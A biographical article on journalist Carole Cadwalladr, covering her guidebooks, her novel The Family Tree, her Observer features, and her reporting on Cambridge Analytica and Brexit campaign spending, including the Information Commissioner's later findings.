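# Carole Cadwalladr's career: novelist, Observer feature writer and co-founder of The Nerve

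## Guidebooks, the Daily Telegraph and The Family Tree, to 2005

Carole Cadwalladr (born 1969) is a British journalist and the author of one novel. She wrote for the Sunday newspaper The Observer for twenty years and is best known for her reporting on Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used data from millions of Facebook profiles. In 2025, after the paper changed hands, she and four former colleagues founded an independent publication, The Nerve. She came to investigative reporting by an unlikely route, with no background in investigations or specialism in politics. She had written guidebooks, travel journalism, a comic novel about genetics and a decade's worth of long newspaper articles, and was well into her forties before technology companies became her main subject.

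The Observer, first published in December 1791, is the oldest Sunday newspaper in the world. Guardian Media Group, which owns the daily Guardian, bought it in 1993 and ran the two as sister papers until 2025. They shared a website as well as an owner, and Americans sometimes call the Observer the Sunday edition of the Guardian, but it was much older and had its own editor. A feature writer produces profiles, interviews and long narrative articles. Unlike a news reporter, who has to fit the day's facts into a few hundred words and stay out of the story, a feature writer may have weeks, several thousand words and the freedom to write in the first person. Cadwalladr often wrote in the first person, and Sarah Donaldson, her editor at the Observer, said in *The Investigator*, Elisabeth Zerofsky's 2019 profile in Columbia Journalism Review, that Cadwalladr writes the way she talks.

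### From Prague to the travel desk

Cadwalladr grew up in South Wales, went to a comprehensive school in Cardiff and arrived at Oxford in 1988. In her second year, which began in autumn 1989, she interrupted her degree to teach English in Prague. She must have got there around the time the Communist government fell that November, or soon after. She then went back, finished her degree and found work on guidebooks.

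Cadwalladr worked on guidebooks to Russia and Lebanon for Traveller's Survival Kit, a series from the Oxford publisher Vacation Work. She and Anna Sutton did additional research for the volume on Russia and the Republics (1995), which Emily Hatchwell and Simon Calder wrote. She and Sutton then co-wrote *Lebanon* (1996), about a country whose fifteen-year civil war had ended in 1990. Columbia Journalism Review describes her guidebooks as covering the countries of the former Soviet bloc, which is only partly right, since Lebanon never belonged to it. According to its blurb on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, *Lebanon* offered tourists and business travellers advice on cheap beds and meals, officialdom and what to do when things went wrong.

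Captain Gunnar Grut, at the headquarters of the United Nations force in Lebanon, faxed Vacation Work to ask whether he could use the map on page 15 of the guide. His unit's own maps covered only its area of operations in the south, and his soldiers had started to travel further. He offered in return to recommend the book to more than 600 Norwegian troops. The Independent's travel column reported that the publisher had agreed, and offered a copy of the guide to the reader who could name the least suitable book for an army to rely on. Cadwalladr wrote about the guidebook trade again in October 2007, in an Observer article headed "Journey's end for the guidebook gurus?"

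By her mid-twenties she was in London and had concluded, as she told Zerofsky, that "I'd better actually do something". The Daily Telegraph, a conservative national daily, took her on as a trainee, paid for her to take a journalism course and then put her on its travel desk. Penguin Random House's author's note, *Carole Cadwalladr*, opens with her nomination as Best Specialist Writer at the British Press Awards; her specialism was travel. In an interview on the book-recommendation site BookBrowse, given around the time the novel was published, she said that the quirky, the extreme and the slightly comic had always appealed to her, in places as much as in people, and she would later look for the same qualities as a feature writer.

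In 2003 she took a buyout, a payment for leaving her job, and used the time to write fiction. She seems to have started the novel earlier. She told her interviewer that she had written a 60,000-word first draft "in a blur" during a holiday from work, then accidentally wiped it from her hard drive. If so, the buyout would have paid for the second attempt.

### A novel in the form of a thesis

*The Family Tree* (2005) is the doctoral thesis that its narrator, Rebecca Monroe, is writing on British popular culture in the late 1970s. It opens with dictionary definitions of "beginning" and "fate", the second numbered 1.1, as if in an academic paper. Graphs, charts, multiple-choice questions and examples of faulty logic follow, along with footnotes on the soap opera Dallas and the game show Sale of the Century.

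After the definitions, a caravan appears in the Monroes' driveway. Rebecca is eight and, as she puts it, "susceptible to the idea that technology could change your life". The brochure says the family will travel as it pleases, but the Monroes go where their mother tells them, which is Norfolk. The joke introduces the book's subject, which is how far people choose their lives and how much something else has already decided for them.

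The story takes place in three periods. In 1940s Yorkshire, Rebecca's grandmother Alicia falls in love with Cecil, a Jamaican airman, but they are forced apart and she hurriedly marries her first cousin Herbert. In the 1970s, Rebecca grows up in a suburb with her sister Tiffany and their mother Doreen, a house-proud social climber with manic depression. This part ends in July 1981, on the day Prince Charles marries Diana Spencer, when Doreen locks herself in the bathroom after a fraught party and kills herself. In the present, Alicia has Alzheimer's disease, and Rebecca is unhappily married to Alistair Betterton, a behavioural geneticist.

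Alistair represents the nature side of the nature-nurture debate and has written a popular book on the subject. The first edition was dedicated to his darling wife, but the second left the dedication out, apparently for lack of space. He uses the term genetic predisposition for what Rebecca calls fate. He shows her a map of how populations spread across Europe and explains that she is the sum of other people's pasts, rather than of her own as she had supposed.

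Cadwalladr gives her narrator practical reasons to care who is right. Rebecca's grandparents were cousins, her mother had a serious mental illness, and she discovers that she is pregnant by a man who doesn't want children. If Alistair is right, she may have inherited the illness, and perhaps the child has too. He also has a professional interest, since he is using her in his research on whether mental illness passes down the female line. But what Rebecca learns about Alicia makes her doubt the family history that any such conclusion would depend on.

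Cadwalladr loosely modelled the husband in *The Family Tree* on Steven Pinker, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Pinker is a Harvard cognitive scientist whose book *The Blank Slate* argues against the idea that the mind has no inborn character. In an endorsement published by Penguin Random House, he called Cadwalladr's book "a poignant and intelligent first novel", and the two later corresponded.

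### How she built it

In the BookBrowse interview, Cadwalladr said she would be lying if she claimed a grand design for the novel. The lost draft had started with Tiffany's husband James in a midlife crisis, but he barely appears in the finished book. She continued with two plots, one set in the 1970s and one in the 1940s, and realised after a few months that they did not fit together. She said the sensible thing would have been to cut one, but she wrote a third instead. Moving part of one story disrupted the other two, and she spent months rearranging chapters and envying novelists with a single narrator and timeline. She defended the result by saying that people learn about their families in the same way, in scraps that often contradict each other.

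The genetics also came late to the novel. She was already wondering why anyone would want to read about this particular family when she found *The Selfish Gene* on her shelf, in which the biologist Richard Dawkins explains evolution from the point of view of the gene. She had owned it for about ten years without opening it. It gave her a framework, and she stocked up on popular science books at her local bookshop. One finding completely changed her mind about parenting. As she remembered it, adopted siblings who grow up in the same home turn out no more alike than two strangers. Much of the science persuaded her, though not completely. She said that rationally she probably agreed with Alistair, but "emotionally, I'm in Rebecca's camp". Her interest in genetics continued after the novel, and in 2013 it led her to take a DNA test for an Observer article.

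Cadwalladr's earlier travel writing influenced *The Family Tree* indirectly. Another journalist had suggested to her that the novel was an "anti-travel book", because something thwarts the Monroes every time they try to go away, and she saw some truth in this. She thought travel gives people the illusion of free will. She wanted to explore whether free will exists by writing about characters stuck in a suburb, among relatives who had already decided who they were. She also enjoyed the freedom of fiction. In journalism, she said, the subject dictates the style and the argument has to fit the facts, but in fiction, "if the facts don't fit, you just get rid of them".

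### Reviews and prizes

American reviewers liked *The Family Tree* very much. Kirkus Reviews gave it a star, the magazine's mark of special merit, and singled out the way small details, such as an overheard scrap of talk or the colour of a sister's eyes, grow into disastrous misunderstandings. Publishers Weekly called it "utterly winning" and predicted a large audience. In BookPage, Zibart thought that a less skilled writer would have let the same plots turn maudlin. Several critics also distanced the novel from "chick-lit", the trade's label for light fiction aimed at young women. Kirkus insisted that it wasn't chick-lit, and People told its readers not to be fooled by the label. In 2005, a funny first novel by a woman about marriages and mothers was evidently likely to be labelled that way, even if it had footnotes.

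In the most searching review, *The Family Tree, by Carole Cadwalladr*, the British critic Taylor (2005) admired the dialogue, the comedy and the Yorkshire triangle of Alicia, Cecil and Herbert. She was much less impressed by Rebecca's immediate family. She found Doreen a caricature overloaded with 1970s brand names, the father barely developed and Alistair a cardboard scientist. She thought the footnotes, which Zibart had found hilarious, were "rather tiresome", and that the nature and nurture debate had become "wearisome and unwieldy" by the end.

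The complaint about Alistair is partly fair. He alone represents one side of the argument, and because he is manipulative and wrong about his own marriage, readers can easily reject his science along with him. In *The Family Tree*, a review for a professional journal, the psychiatrist Matthews (2005) saw more purpose in the portrait. She observed that Alistair, who explains every relationship by genes, is as literal-minded as Rebecca and Tiffany were when they were little girls trying to make sense of the adults. She thought too many characters appear too early but that the second half sorts them out, and she recommended the book for the summer.

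The cover of Penguin's paperback of *The Family Tree* quotes the Independent on Sunday as saying "Deft, poignant yet savage ... Cadwalladr has real talent". The words are from Taylor's review, but the ellipsis omits nearly all of her objections. In the review, she mentions Cadwalladr's talent to explain why the book's faults are a pity.

BookBrowse's *Carole Cadwalladr Biography, Books, and Similar Authors* lists four shortlistings and no wins: the 2006 Commonwealth Writers' Prize, the Authors' Club award for a first novel, the Waverton Good Read Award (for which residents of a Cheshire village read and judge British debuts) and the Wales Book of the Year. The Commonwealth prize for a first book went to Mark McWatt, as the novelist Lalami (2006) noted in *Another Day, Another Prize*. The evidence supports at most three of the shortlistings, because the Welsh one does not match the organiser's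 records. Literature Wales' *Wales Book of the Year 2006* names three English-language books, by Robert Minhinnick, Kitty Sewell and Ifor Thomas, and its *Wales Book of the Year 2005* names three others, but neither list includes Cadwalladr's. Perhaps she reached a longlist and somebody later misremembered it.

BBC Radio 4 broadcast a five-part dramatisation of the novel, and the Daily Mail chose it for its book club. The Observer's critic called it "thoughtful and immensely entertaining", and the paper asked Cadwalladr to contribute to an article by six new novelists on being published. Lalami's *Debut Authors Talk About Their Work* reproduced part of Cadwalladr's contribution. Her father, who according to family legend had last read a novel in 1962, had said hers was very enjoyable but unlikely to win the Booker.

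In the BookBrowse interview, she said she had gone back to journalism "briefly" and was impatient to get on with a second novel, whose subject she was too superstitious to reveal. No second novel appeared. The Observer offered her a contract as a feature writer, and she accepted.

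## Feature writing at the Observer, 2005 to 2016

The good reviews of *The Family Tree* seem to have won Cadwalladr the contract, although she had also spent most of a decade at the Daily Telegraph. Columbia Journalism Review calls it a dream job. She was "really delighted" to get it, she told Snoddy (2025) in *Why are people not bothered?*, an interview for the trade magazine InPublishing. She never wanted promotion and was happy writing for every part of the paper, producing features, interviews, opinion pieces and reviews.

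She joined as a contract freelance and remained one for twenty years. A contract freelance has a standing agreement with a paper but is self-employed, without a staff member's rights, such as redundancy pay. Snoddy describes her as an employee in all but name. She mostly worked from home and could spend three months on one subject if she wanted to. The arrangement also gave her more freedom on social media. Donaldson, her editor, said in 2019 that a boss might have told a staff writer to stop answering her critics so freely. The drawbacks appeared later and mattered most after the businessman Arron Banks sued her for libel in 2019, and again when Tortoise Media bought the Observer and did not renew her contract.

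### A generalist

In March 2009 Cadwalladr wrote about Bridgend, a town about twenty miles west of Cardiff, where a number of young people had killed themselves over the previous two years. Her headline, "How Bridgend was damned by distortion", suggests she was writing about the press as much as the town.

Her subjects varied widely over the next few years. In August 2014 she profiled Kim Dotcom, the founder of the file-sharing site Megaupload, who had started a political party in New Zealand while the United States was trying to extradite him. In May 2015 she wrote from Nepal about the aftermath of that April's earthquake. Longform, a website that recommended long articles, selected both pieces and described Nepal as a crisis that the rest of the world had already forgotten. In August 2015 she wrote an opinion piece arguing that Oxford and Cambridge graduates ran British politics whichever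 party was in power.

She also interviewed celebrities, including the singers Adele and Marilyn Manson. Gulf News, a Dubai newspaper, carried her profiles of the crime writer Patricia Cornwell, the media entrepreneur Arianna Huffington and Brené Brown, a researcher whose talks and books on shame had made her a self-help star. Her other subjects included food waste and "smart drugs", pills people take to concentrate better.

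Technology was one of Cadwalladr's many interests, but she kept returning to it, and for most of this period she was enthusiastic about it. Chace, a blogger who follows artificial intelligence, introduced her to his readers as a feature writer and novelist who had written a series of speculative pieces on the impact of technology.

### TED and the genome

Cadwalladr traces her enthusiasm for technology to 2005, when Steven Pinker, the loose model for the geneticist husband in her novel, invited her to TED, a series of conferences at which scientists, inventors and entrepreneurs give short talks. TED had existed since 1984 but was still little known to the public, because it did not start putting its talks online until 2006. "It was still the secret rulers of the universe," she told Columbia Journalism Review. She heard Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, and the physicist David Deutsch,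 and was excited by the new ways of collaborating online. Snoddy's account differs slightly, saying she was sent to TED after she had joined the Observer. The accounts could both be true if Pinker's invitation became an assignment. She told Snoddy that TED "blew my mind" and turned her into "a bit of a techno utopian".

For an article in June 2013, Cadwalladr attended a symposium run by Illumina, a company that makes machines for reading DNA, and had her own genome sequenced. The Observer New Review, the paper's culture and ideas supplement, put the article on its cover with the line "I don't have a gene for conscientiousness".

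Cadwalladr's article made the science writer Philip Ball "seethe" at what the company and its guests had told her. *In the genes?* (Ball, 2013) objected to a senior vice-president's promise that people would be able to surf their genomes and find out "everything" about themselves. Ball pointed out that researchers had already linked at least 500 genes to some types of diabetes, so nobody could expect to find one gene for each disease or trait. He was just as annoyed by the excitement over Angelina Jolie, who had recently had a double mastectomy because she carried a high-risk variant of the gene BRCA1. One speaker thought Jolie's announcement would propel genomic medicine forward. Ball wondered whether anyone at the meeting had asked if she had made the right choice.

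Ball thought the article itself was fine, and that Cadwalladr had related what she heard well. That is limited praise, since much of what she heard was a sales pitch. In *The Family Tree* she had given her narrator good reasons to doubt a confident geneticist, and she could have used some of that doubt at the symposium. The cover line was probably not her fault. One of Ball's readers noted that the phrase "gene for" did not appear in the article.

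### A week at Amazon

A few months later, in the run-up to Christmas, she worked for a week as a temp at Amazon's warehouse near Swansea. A reporter had already toured the building that autumn, with the company's permission, for The Independent's *The thinking outside the box*, and the BBC programme Panorama had sent in a young man with a hidden camera. The Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon UK* describes his job as a "picker", fetching customers' orders from the shelves. His targets required him to find an item every 33 seconds, with a handset counting down the time, and to walk as many as 11 miles in a ten-hour shift. Amazon denied that it exploited its workers.

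Cadwalladr's article appeared about a week after the BBC film. She agreed that the work was hard and physical, but wrote that lots of jobs were, and "That's not the thing that bothers people". According to ChannelX, a trade site for online retailers, the temps were bothered by not knowing whether they would still have a job after Christmas. Most of them wanted to stay. Work could also stop without warning, as it did on one of her shifts when the sun came out, orders dried up "like a tap", and managers told everyone to stop picking. A reader of the site added that she had mentioned Amazon's investment in a new automated system, which he took to mean that most of the jobs would eventually go.

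ChannelX complained that yet another reporter had "wangled her way" into the warehouse, but found her article much more balanced than the BBC's film. It concluded that people should buy from Amazon all year round and give someone in Swansea a permanent job, which she is unlikely to have intended. Six years later, Columbia Journalism Review called the same article "scathing". Both descriptions can be true, because she seems to have been fair to the people who wanted the work and hard on the company that offered it to them for a few weeks at a time. ChannelX had more reason to notice the fairness, since its readers include people who sell through Amazon.

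A week in one building could not establish what all of Amazon's 15,000 seasonal workers wanted, but later research supports her emphasis on insecurity. *Fulfilling the ‘British way’* (Briken and Taylor, 2018) draws on testimony from workers at the same warehouse, most of them agency temps. It describes low pay in an area with very few jobs, where a benefits system that could cut people's payments added to the pressure to take any available job. If this account is right, the temps' wish to stay is weak evidence that Amazon was a good employer. ChannelX had conceded that there was little other work in Swansea.

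After her article criticising Amazon came out, Cadwalladr began to wonder what the company might do if it wanted revenge. She had previously let another company read her entire genome, apparently without asking where the results would go. She now looked for the data and found it in Amazon's cloud, the computer storage that Amazon rents out to other businesses. She later said that she had heard about Amazon's ruthlessness and asked herself, "How can that information be used?" Nothing in her account suggests that Amazon ever looked at it.

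### Kurzweil and Snowden

In February 2014, she published an interview with Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who had become a director of engineering at Google at the end of 2012. He told her that by 2029 computers would understand human language, learn from experience and outsmart even the cleverest people. The Independent's *Robots will be smarter than us all by 2029* reported on the interview and noted that he had correctly predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat a chess champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. "My views are not radical any more," Kurzweil said, and he thought that Apple's voice assistant Siri and Google's self-driving cars had helped to persuade the public.

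As an example of what machines could not yet do, he also told her about Watson, an IBM system that had read 200 million pages of Wikipedia without understanding what it means for John to sell something. Dowd (2014) borrowed the example in *Silicon Valley Sharknado*, a New York Times column, and reported that he expected "the singularity", the moment when computers overtake human brains, in 2045.

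Cadwalladr appears to have let Kurzweil explain himself at length. The remarks that other papers picked up are mostly patient explanations, of the kind people give to a curious interviewer who isn't trying to catch them out. Chace called the article detailed and worth reading despite the obligatory photograph from The Terminator, which he blamed on a sub-editor. The headline asked a question, and he recalled with relief the old newspaper rule that the answer to such questions is usually no. The interview led the columnist Edie Lush to spend much of a week exploring Kurzweil's ideas. In The Week's *Get ready for Singularity*, she reported that he expected computers to gain "consciousness" by 2029. Lush took this to mean only that machines would make their own decisions, although it sounds like a much larger claim than outsmarting people.

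Cadwalladr had another scare in October 2014, at the Observer Ideas festival in London. Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents about mass surveillance by the American and British intelligence agencies, appeared over Skype from Moscow. John Naughton, who wrote about technology for the Observer, interviewed him. In *After Snowden, what?*, Naughton called the link "comically dysfunctional" and compared the interview to a philosophical discussion by smoke signals. Snowden could not hear the questions, so Cadwalladr sat offstage and typed them to him as instant messages.

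She also covered the event for the Guardian in *Edward Snowden* (2014), which quotes Snowden as saying there were "really no limits" to what GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, could do. He argued that the government should justify its need for people's data, and that people should not have to explain why the government didn't need it. *Edward Snowden says British surveillance is out of control* (Benson, 2014) reports that he also accused the British media of doing the public a disservice by giving surveillance so little coverage.

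Snowden was talking mainly about governments, but Cadwalladr was thinking about how much the large technology companies could find out about people, and she felt intensely vulnerable. "Suddenly, I was just alive to the authoritarian possibilities of that," she recalled. She imagined that an enemy who had somebody's whole genome could design a poison that would work only on that person, though she admitted that this was the stuff of science fiction.

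This is her own account of how she changed her mind, given to Columbia Journalism Review in 2019, when she was already famous as a critic of technology companies. The events happened, and Naughton's column confirms the trouble with the link, but the change was probably slower and less tidy than her account suggests. The magazine puts the Snowden event a few months after the Amazon article, but the gap was more than ten months, and her long interview with one of Google's directors came in between. She also didn't become a technology reporter immediately after the Snowden event, and was in Nepal the following spring.

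### How she wrote

Cadwalladr's prose is chatty and playful, with many rhetorical questions and asides about herself. Columbia Journalism Review compares reading her to joining a quest inside her mind. She usually took part in what she was reporting on, for example by taking a warehouse job or a DNA test, so she could tell the story through what happened to her.

Cadwalladr often makes her argument through jokes. Amazon calls its warehouses fulfilment centres, and she wrote that this one fulfilled the "wilder reaches" of consumer desire. Her examples included a dog onesie and a cat scratching post in the shape of a record player. The list is funny, and it also reminds readers that all the walking in the warehouse was to fetch products like these.

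She also relied on conversation. "Chatting to people was the foundational skill that I had," she said of her years as a feature writer. It worked better in Swansea than at the Illumina symposium. In Swansea she was among the temps, who had nothing to sell her, and she got a better story than the one about sore feet. At the symposium the people talking were selling sequencing machines or excited about what the machines could do, and Ball had to supply the objections.

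She did not think of this work as investigative. Even in 2018, when Phillips asked her how she had got into investigative journalism, she said she hesitated to use the term and was "very much a features writer". Her December 2016 article on Google's search suggestions, which took her into politics, also began with something she did herself. Late one Sunday night, she typed the start of a question into the search bar.

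## Reporting on Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and the Brexit campaigns, from 2016

### Google and Robert Mercer

When Cadwalladr typed "are jews" into Google, its suggestions included "are jews a race?" and "are jews evil?", and she clicked on the second. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the third result was a neo-Nazi website, and the sixth was a Yahoo forum where one user accused Jews of taking over marketing and the media. When she searched for "did the holocaust happen", she got a whole page of results claiming that it didn't.

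The Observer published Cadwalladr's article "Google, democracy and the truth about internet search" on 4 December 2016. Daring Fireball's *It's the Equivalent of Going Into a Library and Asking a Librarian* (2016) took its title from the article's comparison of a Google search to a librarian who answers a question about Judaism with ten books of hate. Jonathan Albright, who taught communications at Elon University in North Carolina, had mapped the network of right-wing sites behind such results and helped her understand how they had gamed Google's rankings. She returned to his findings a week later in *Google is not just a platform* (2016).

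On Christmas Eve, Google sent the Observer a letter threatening legal action. The letter revived the fear Cadwalladr had felt after her Amazon article, because the Guardian's email ran on Gmail and Google held about ten years of her searches. A Google press officer also rang her editors regularly to discourage them from running her work.

Albright had also told her about Cambridge Analytica. She quoted him in the December article and wrote that both Donald Trump's campaign and Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, had employed the firm. She never established that Vote Leave had done so. Her later reporting connected the firm with Leave.EU, an unofficial campaign, and Vote Leave with a different contractor.

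Her next long article, on 26 February 2017, was about Robert Mercer, the American hedge fund billionaire who owned most of Cambridge Analytica and was Trump's biggest donor. She also looked at automated accounts and websites that spread propaganda. When she asked Phil Howard for a smoking gun, he told her there were "smoking machine guns" (quoted in Oxford Internet Institute, 2017).

Cadwalladr made the important discovery over coffee with an associate of Arron Banks, the insurance businessman behind Leave.EU. The associate had offered to talk on the phone, but she asked to meet him. He showed her photographs of the UKIP leader Nigel Farage with Trump in Trump Tower, then told her that Cambridge Analytica had worked for Leave.EU. She rang the Electoral Commission, which confirmed that a campaign had to declare a gift of services as a donation. She now knew what the law required, but still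 had to show that the firm had provided a service worth declaring, so Columbia Journalism Review goes too far in saying that this is how she learned Leave.EU had broken the law. Cambridge Analytica said it had done no work for Leave.EU, paid or unpaid.

The article prompted investigations by the Electoral Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. It also infuriated Dominic Cummings, Vote Leave's chief strategist, who tweeted that it was "full of errors" and that Cambridge Analytica had played "~0% role" in the referendum.

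### "The Great British Brexit Robbery"

In *The Great British Brexit Robbery*, published on 7 May 2017, Cadwalladr reported on AggregateIQ, a little-known company in Victoria, British Columbia. Vote Leave had spent £3.9 million of its £7 million budget with the company. Three other pro-Brexit groups, BeLeave, Veterans for Britain and Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionist Party, had spent another £757,750. Under British law, campaigns that worked together had to declare their spending jointly, and these had not. In the week before the vote, Vote Leave had also given £625,000 to BeLeave, which was run by a fashion student.

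A source noticed that AggregateIQ had the same address and telephone number as "SCL Canada", which Cambridge Analytica's website listed as an overseas office. (SCL was the British military and election contractor from which Cambridge Analytica grew.) The listing vanished a day later. A former employee whom Cadwalladr called Paul told her that AggregateIQ had built Cambridge Analytica's software and held its database.

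This was good reporting, and it raised a fair question about how four campaigns had found the same obscure supplier. But she went much further, writing that Mercer had "helped to bring about the biggest constitutional change to Britain in a century". Her main evidence was that he owned AggregateIQ's intellectual property, so the company would have needed his permission to work for Vote Leave. Even if true, this does not show that he directed the work, let alone that the advertisements decided the result. Cummings told her that a colleague had found AggregateIQ on the internet. She did not believe him, because a search limited to late 2015 and early 2016 produced no mention of the company.

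Paul also told her to find Christopher Wylie, who had brought data and personalised political messages to Cambridge Analytica. "I did find Chris Wylie," she wrote. "He refused to comment." Ten months later, in *I made Steve Bannon’s psychological warfare tool* (2018), she revealed that he had become her source that spring and had supplied some of the evidence for the May article. Presumably he had refused only to be quoted. She was protecting a source with good reason to be nervous, but her readers would have thought he wasn't talking to her.

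### Persuading Christopher Wylie

Cadwalladr had reached Wylie by going through LinkedIn and writing to everyone who had worked for Cambridge Analytica. For a while nobody replied. Eventually one former employee agreed to meet her and told her that Wylie was the person who knew about the Facebook data.

Wylie was a 27-year-old Canadian. He and Cadwalladr talked on the phone every day, sometimes for two hours, and first met in person two months later, when he came to London. She took about a year to persuade him to speak publicly. She told Pearson in *It Honestly Feels Like We’re in the Middle of a Government Cover-Up* that he was glad she had found him but had clear ideas about the protection he would need. Wylie later credited her "patient, caring and collaborative approach" in a tweet quoted by Brown (2018) in *Observer’s Carole Cadwalladr wins Orwell Prize for Journalism*.

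Cadwalladr considered giving the story to the Guardian's news team, but they could not work out how to fit it into 700 words, because readers needed to understand a personality quiz, a Cambridge academic, a military contractor and an American billionaire. She had also taken to heart the documentary maker Adam Curtis's remark that reporters had failed during the financial crisis because they had not made a boring subject interesting. So she went to the Observer's review desk, where most of the staff were women, and told them the men in the newsroom weren't up to it. She recalled saying, "The women are going to have to do this."

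Cadwalladr told Phillips in GIJN's *In Conversation with Carole Cadwalladr* that her long articles about Mercer had gone viral in a way she doubted ordinary news reports would have. Her interview with Wylie, *I made Steve Bannon's psychological warfare tool*, therefore starts with Wylie himself. It recalls that he did not yet have pink hair when she met him, then describes his jokes, his cleverness and his age before it reaches the data.

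The Observer published the interview in March 2018 alongside a conventional news story that set out the facts in order. It worked with the New York Times and the British broadcaster Channel 4 to get international attention, and Cadwalladr shared a byline in the New York Times with Matthew Rosenberg and Nicholas Confessore. The partnership also gave the Observer useful protection. Just before publication, Facebook sent the paper a letter threatening to sue. Cadwalladr's colleague Emma Graham-Harrison rang the New York Times and found that it had received nothing similar. English libel law favours claimants much more than American law does.

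The Observer reported that the academic Aleksandr Kogan had collected the Facebook data through an app he built called thisisyourdigitallife. He paid hundreds of thousands of people to take a personality test on it. They agreed to share their data for academic use, but the app also collected information about their Facebook friends without the friends' consent. Cambridge Analytica used the results to profile American voters so that it could aim political advertisements at them. Wylie said the firm had built models to "target their inner demons".

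Much of this was already public, but few people had noticed. Two articles published before the referendum had described the firm's use of Facebook data, and Cadwalladr had explained Kogan's quiz in May 2017. In March 2018 she also had documents and, most importantly, a named insider who could describe the work as a participant.

After the reporting, Cambridge Analytica suspended its chief executive, Alexander Nix, and closed within months, while Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, had to answer questions in Congress. Britain fined Facebook £500,000, and Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* reports that American regulators approved a $5 billion fine in July 2019.

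### 50 million, 87 million and 30 million

The Observer first reported, citing documents its reporters had seen, that the app had gathered information on "more than 50 million" people. Facebook later estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people worldwide. Both figures are much larger than the number of people who took the test because they include the test-takers' friends.

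The ICO (2020) found that Kogan had shared data on about 30 million registered American voters with SCL and Cambridge Analytica, so it is misleading to say, as many accounts do, that Cambridge Analytica held the data of 87 million people. About 300,000 people worldwide had used Kogan's app. By one of Facebook's counts, just over a thousand of them were in Britain, yet the app had collected data on at least a million British users.

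### Shahmir Sanni and Vote Leave

A week after the Wylie interview, Cadwalladr published one with Shahmir Sanni, a former Vote Leave volunteer, who said the campaign had deliberately exceeded the legal spending limit. The interview could have caused as much trouble as Wylie's but, according to Columbia Journalism Review, it had little impact because most of the British media ignored it. Cadwalladr suspected that pro-Brexit papers did not want to question the referendum result, and she was especially disappointed in the BBC. "If it doesn't happen on the BBC, it doesn't happen in Britain," she said. Vote Leave eventually agreed to pay a fine over its spending.

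Cadwalladr was still learning the job when David Leigh, a former investigations editor of the Guardian, called the Wylie story the scariest investigation he had read that year. She was surprised, and then worried that she didn't know what an investigative reporter did. She asked Clare Rewcastle Brown, who had helped expose a multibillion-dollar money-laundering scheme. Rewcastle Brown said that men went crazy for big data leaks, but that all her own stories had come from a person.

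Farage had refused to talk to Cadwalladr for years, so she rang his radio show under false names until the programme stopped taking her calls. She then flew to Australia for one of his talks and paid an extra $200 to go backstage, where he posed for a photograph with her before he realised who she was. Asked whether these methods were unconventional, her editor, Donaldson, replied, "But they're unconventional people". Donaldson, who later co-founded The Nerve, had lent Cadwalladr her own credit card for the ticket.

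### The Orwell Prize and the Pulitzer

Cadwalladr won the Orwell Prize for Journalism on 25 June 2018. According to the Orwell Foundation's *Winners of the Orwell Prize 2018 Revealed* (2018), her winning work covered the impact of big data on the EU referendum and the 2016 American election. David Bell, who chaired the judges, said that Orwell "would have loved it".

Cadwalladr had submitted three articles for the Orwell Prize, all from 2017: the Mercer piece, "The Great British Brexit Robbery" and "My fear and fury in the eye of the Russia-Leave storm", which appeared on 19 November. The prize's website dates the second to 7 May 2018, but this must be an error. The European Press Prize, which also nominated the article, gives the year as 2017, and in it Cadwalladr refers to a general election a month away, which Britain held that June. She therefore won the Orwell for articles she wrote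 before the Wylie interview, although press reports connected the prize with the interview. She told Pearson that the prize gave her "a kind of heft and gravity" that she had lacked.

The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* (2019) names the staff of the New York Times, "with contributions from Carole Cadwalladr", as a finalist in national reporting, and Cadwalladr is often called a Pulitzer finalist herself. The entry contained eight pieces on Facebook and other technology companies. The Wall Street Journal won, for revealing Trump's secret payments to two women. Cadwalladr's other honours included a Polk Award shared with New York Times reporters, a Gerald Loeb Award, several British Journalism Awards, the Stieg Larsson Prize and the Hay Festival's medal for journalism.

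### Her critics and the Information Commissioner

By 2019 Cadwalladr had a large following and many enemies. A profile on the website of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, sums up her opponents' view that she was a conspiracy theorist who pushed her stories beyond the facts. Some of the abuse was sexist. The BBC presenter Andrew Neil called her a "mad cat woman", and Leave.EU edited her head into a spoof of the film Airplane. She told Pearson that the day after the video appeared, an editor from outside the Observer said she was too much of a risk and wanted another journalist to check her reporting.

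The editor of a conservative London paper told Columbia Journalism Review that Cadwalladr had become an activist who put her political mission before accuracy. She answered that "the easiest way to attack the story is to attack me". She said she had deliberately avoided the politics of Brexit and cared only whether the vote had been lawful and democratic. That is hard to reconcile with the end of "The Great British Brexit Robbery", where she wrote that letting the result stand would mean giving "our implicit consent". In 2019, while accepting a prize in front of journalists from mostly pro-Brexit papers, she said the referendum had not been free or fair, and they jeered. She was a campaigner by then, but that does not mean she was wrong about election spending.

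Cadwalladr had to correct some articles, including a follow-up on Brexit funding. Columbia Journalism Review points out that investigative stories often need small fixes. The larger problem was how much influence she attributed to Cambridge Analytica. She raised this objection herself in May 2017 and quoted a former employee's reply that Mercer was too clever to spend $15 million on "bullshit", but this shows only that Mercer believed in the product. When Pearson asked for evidence that the firm had affected the referendum, Cadwalladr talked about its links with AggregateIQ, which did not answer the question. She told a German television interviewer that she found the idea that targeted advertising had no impact "farcical".

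Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, gave Parliament her final conclusions in a letter of 2 October 2020. Her staff had examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. They found that Cambridge Analytica had built its models mainly with common, freely available software, and saw no sign of secret technology. The models had some success for people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for others. The firm's own employees doubted the methods and worried about their bosses' public claims. Denham suspected that Kogan's data had played some part in the 2016 American election, but could not tell which data the firm had used in which campaign.

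Denham concluded that Cambridge Analytica had taken no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about UKIP data. The firm appeared to have done a little work for Leave.EU, analysing UKIP's membership list. The data Kogan supplied could not have helped, because it was about American voters. Denham also did not find that Vote Leave and the smaller campaigns had shared personal data through AggregateIQ.

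The letter weakened Cadwalladr's biggest claim but supported some of her reporting. Denham described evidence of a "very close relationship" between SCL and AggregateIQ, including Facebook bills for AggregateIQ's advertising that SCL had paid directly. AggregateIQ maintained that SCL was only a client.

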